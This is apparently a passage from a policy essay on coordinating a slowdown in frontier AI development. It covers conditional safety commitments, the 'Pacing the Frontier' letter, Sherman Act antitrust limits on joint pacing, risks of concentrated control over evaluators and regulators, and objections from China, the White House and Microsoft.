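| Rosenbacke: publication | Any one laboratory | A named person, a date, a number and a tested stop | Readers, and later an independent body | No, once published | The first mover loses little |
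| Rosenbacke: contract | A set number of laboratories | Whether agreed reviews are complete | The supervisor | A laboratory can withdraw | The stops don't take effect |
| Rosenbacke: law | A legislature | Compliance with licensing and reporting duties | Public authorities | By changing the law | The law binds them within its reach |

### Promises that depend on rivals

Developers often make their promises conditional because a company that slows down alone may lose its place at the frontier without making anyone safer. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, requires more safeguards as its models reach specified levels of capability. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) defends such "if-then commitments" as early versions that companies should release, test and improve, even though many are vague. He suggests judging them partly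 by how often a company revises them and whether it resolves the questions it left open.

Revising a policy often can also weaken its promises. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

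The new condition is understandable but very hard to check. An outsider would have to know how good every leading company's unreleased models were, and how large a lead counts as significant. The condition would also rarely hold, because only one company can be well ahead of all the others at any time. If every developer adopted the same rule, at most one would have to pause at a time, and none would if the two best companies were level. Amodei says American frontier laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's November delay is firmer in this respect, because the company announced it without waiting for anyone else.

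The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 depends on governments instead. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an "international effort" to "deliberately pace" AI, according to Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty*. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The number of signatures makes it harder to dismiss the concern as one company's marketing. But the letter is a request to the government, so an auditor has nothing to check. A company could turn the request into a commitment by stating what it would do, and by when, if the government acted.

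For a conditional promise to be checkable, outsiders must be able to observe its condition. For example, a company could promise that from 1 March it will keep each new model out of capabilities research for 60 days, if at least three other developers have signed the same promise by 1 February. Anyone could count the signatures, and evaluators inside each company could then check whether it kept its models out of that research.

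It also matters whether companies wait for each other's signatures or for each other's actions. Suppose developer A will slow down regardless, B and C will each slow down if two others do, D needs three others, and E needs four. If they all wait to see who acts, only A slows down, because each of the others needs to see at least two companies slow down first.

Now suppose they can sign promises that take effect only once three developers have signed. A, B and C can sign safely, because nobody has to slow down until all three are committed. Their signatures satisfy D, and D's signature satisfies E, so all five slow down. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend a similar rule for their supervisor's power to stop training and releases, and compare it to a treaty that binds no country until enough have ratified it.

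### Why developers can't simply agree among themselves

The five developers in this example might be breaking American antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court could treat a joint slowdown as a restriction on output.

The law firm describes two ways a court might judge a pacing agreement. The court could treat it as illegal in itself, like fixing prices or restricting output with no other purpose, in which case even a compelling safety justification would be unlikely to save it. If the restriction were part of a legitimate collaboration, the court would instead weigh the benefits to competition against the harms. An agreement to fund safety research together while each company sets its own timetable would therefore be much safer legally than an agreement to slow down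 together. An existing law on cooperative research offers only partial protection.

Anthropic and OpenAI could both announce embedded evaluators without an antitrust problem, because admitting an evaluator doesn't restrict what a company produces. Amodei recognises that the second step is harder, and mentions government mediation or antitrust waivers in a footnote. A law requiring every developer to wait 60 days would avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying Congress rather than making an agreement. It would also bind developers that don't want to cooperate, which is why Amodei calls regulation the most effective method in a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*.

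So developers can begin on their own, but they probably need the government's help to slow down together.

### Four ways a sequence could give one party control

#### The first mover writes the standard

Anthropic and OpenAI are deciding what embedded evaluators may see before any law defines it, so legislators may well start from the access these two companies are comfortable giving. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that regulating only frontier laboratories lets incumbents write the rules and shut others out. Some evidence supports his objection.

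Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a safety framework to satisfy California's SB 53 but also kept its Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as a sign that a company can submit one document to comply with the law and follow another.

A first mover can also raise standards. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says those companies then take more interest in those practices. This is his own account, and candidates may say what they think Anthropic wants to hear.

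Rosenbacke and colleagues would have an independent body define a complete review, so that the laboratories being judged don't write the rules. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, which would keep Anthropic's current practice from becoming the most that anyone could require. The FRONTIER Act would instead bar states from exceeding federal requirements in the areas it covers.

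#### The leader freezes its lead

The American Conservative argues that pacing would create a cartel of established companies, and Karpf noted that the company proposing it was in the lead. Whether a slowdown protects the leader depends on how the rule works.

Suppose one company is four months ahead of another. If both must wait 60 days after every new model, the second company stays about four months behind. If only models that advance the industry's frontier trigger the wait, the leader has to wait and the second company can catch up. Anthropic's 14-day wait covers models that advance "the frontier of capabilities", so a law that copied this wording might reduce the leader's advantage.

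Anthropic's delay has probably put it at some disadvantage. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. This is some evidence against the charge that Anthropic wants only to protect its position, though it is weak evidence of how a future law would work. Legislators could reduce the danger of a law favouring large companies by tying duties to a model's capability and letting smaller developers share the cost of supervision, but large companies would still find the fixed costs easier to bear.

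#### One evaluator becomes indispensable

METR, Amodei's example of an embedded evaluator, already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. If a law required METR's approval before a new model could help build the next one, METR could hold up the two leading developers by refusing or by falling behind. Officials would also find METR as hard to replace as a licensed verifier.

The supervisor that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose would increase this risk because it could stop a company. They would therefore limit it to a short emergency stop that only the independent body could extend. They would also give the company a fast appeal and record both the supervisor's stops and its decisions not to act. Another remedy is to qualify at least three evaluators and treat agreement between any two as sufficient. New evaluators would need money and training before the law took effect.

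#### A government alone holds the results

A legal waiting period could be as secret as the Fable shutdown if one agency received the test results and could extend the wait without explaining why. Le Pogam calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure and complains that Amodei discusses how to align AI but not how to align the officials who would control it.

Congress could limit the number of extensions, require written reasons and allow a quick appeal. Rosenbacke and colleagues would let governments classify the contents of a decision record but never its existence, and would publish the name of anyone who overrode a warning. Several recipients should also get the findings at the same time. The FRONTIER Act requires this for the developer and the Under Secretary, but a foreign ministry that depends on the model would still have to wait for the redacted version.

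### Objections from Beijing, Washington and Microsoft

The Chinese government dismissed the September plan as fearmongering from a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. The state newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to preserve American dominance and exclude China from global AI governance, in a passage Alberto quotes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

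The plan gives China some grounds for this complaint. Democracies would set common standards in the second step, China would join only in the third, and Amodei would keep the restrictions on its access to advanced chips throughout. In June The Decoder described an earlier essay of his as Cold War logic. Amodei replies that a Chinese lead would be dangerous, and he has welcomed the new channel for reporting incidents. Because his steps don't have to happen in strict order, the United States could invite Chinese experts to help design the checks now, before other countries have settled the standards.

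The New Indian Express draws on a model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one version, the leader pauses while the follower sprints to overtake it. The follower stops sprinting when it comes to believe a catastrophe would hurt it more, not when it has fewer chips. The model suggests that evidence about incidents may persuade Beijing more than another export control would, though it is too simple to predict what Beijing will do.

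President Trump objects that a slowdown would let China catch up. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters. Companies can still admit evaluators or delay their own models, but his opposition makes antitrust waivers and a federal waiting period much less likely.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* challenges his assumption. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if its companies couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies held back new models for another six months, Chinese companies would have to wait longer for models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on American computing power or automated research would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. These estimates are rough, and theft of unreleased models could make them wrong, but they suggest that the United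 States could accept a wait of 60 to 90 days without first reaching an agreement with China.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has warned against oversight by a handful of entities. All of these plans carry that risk, because so few organisations can evaluate a frontier model and a single agency might control the waiting period. More evaluators would help only if they didn't all depend on the same company or official. Rosenbacke and colleagues would also rely on investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers, each of which can refuse to deal with a laboratory that won't say who can stop its models. A hospital, for example, could require that disclosure in its next contract without waiting for Congress or China to act.
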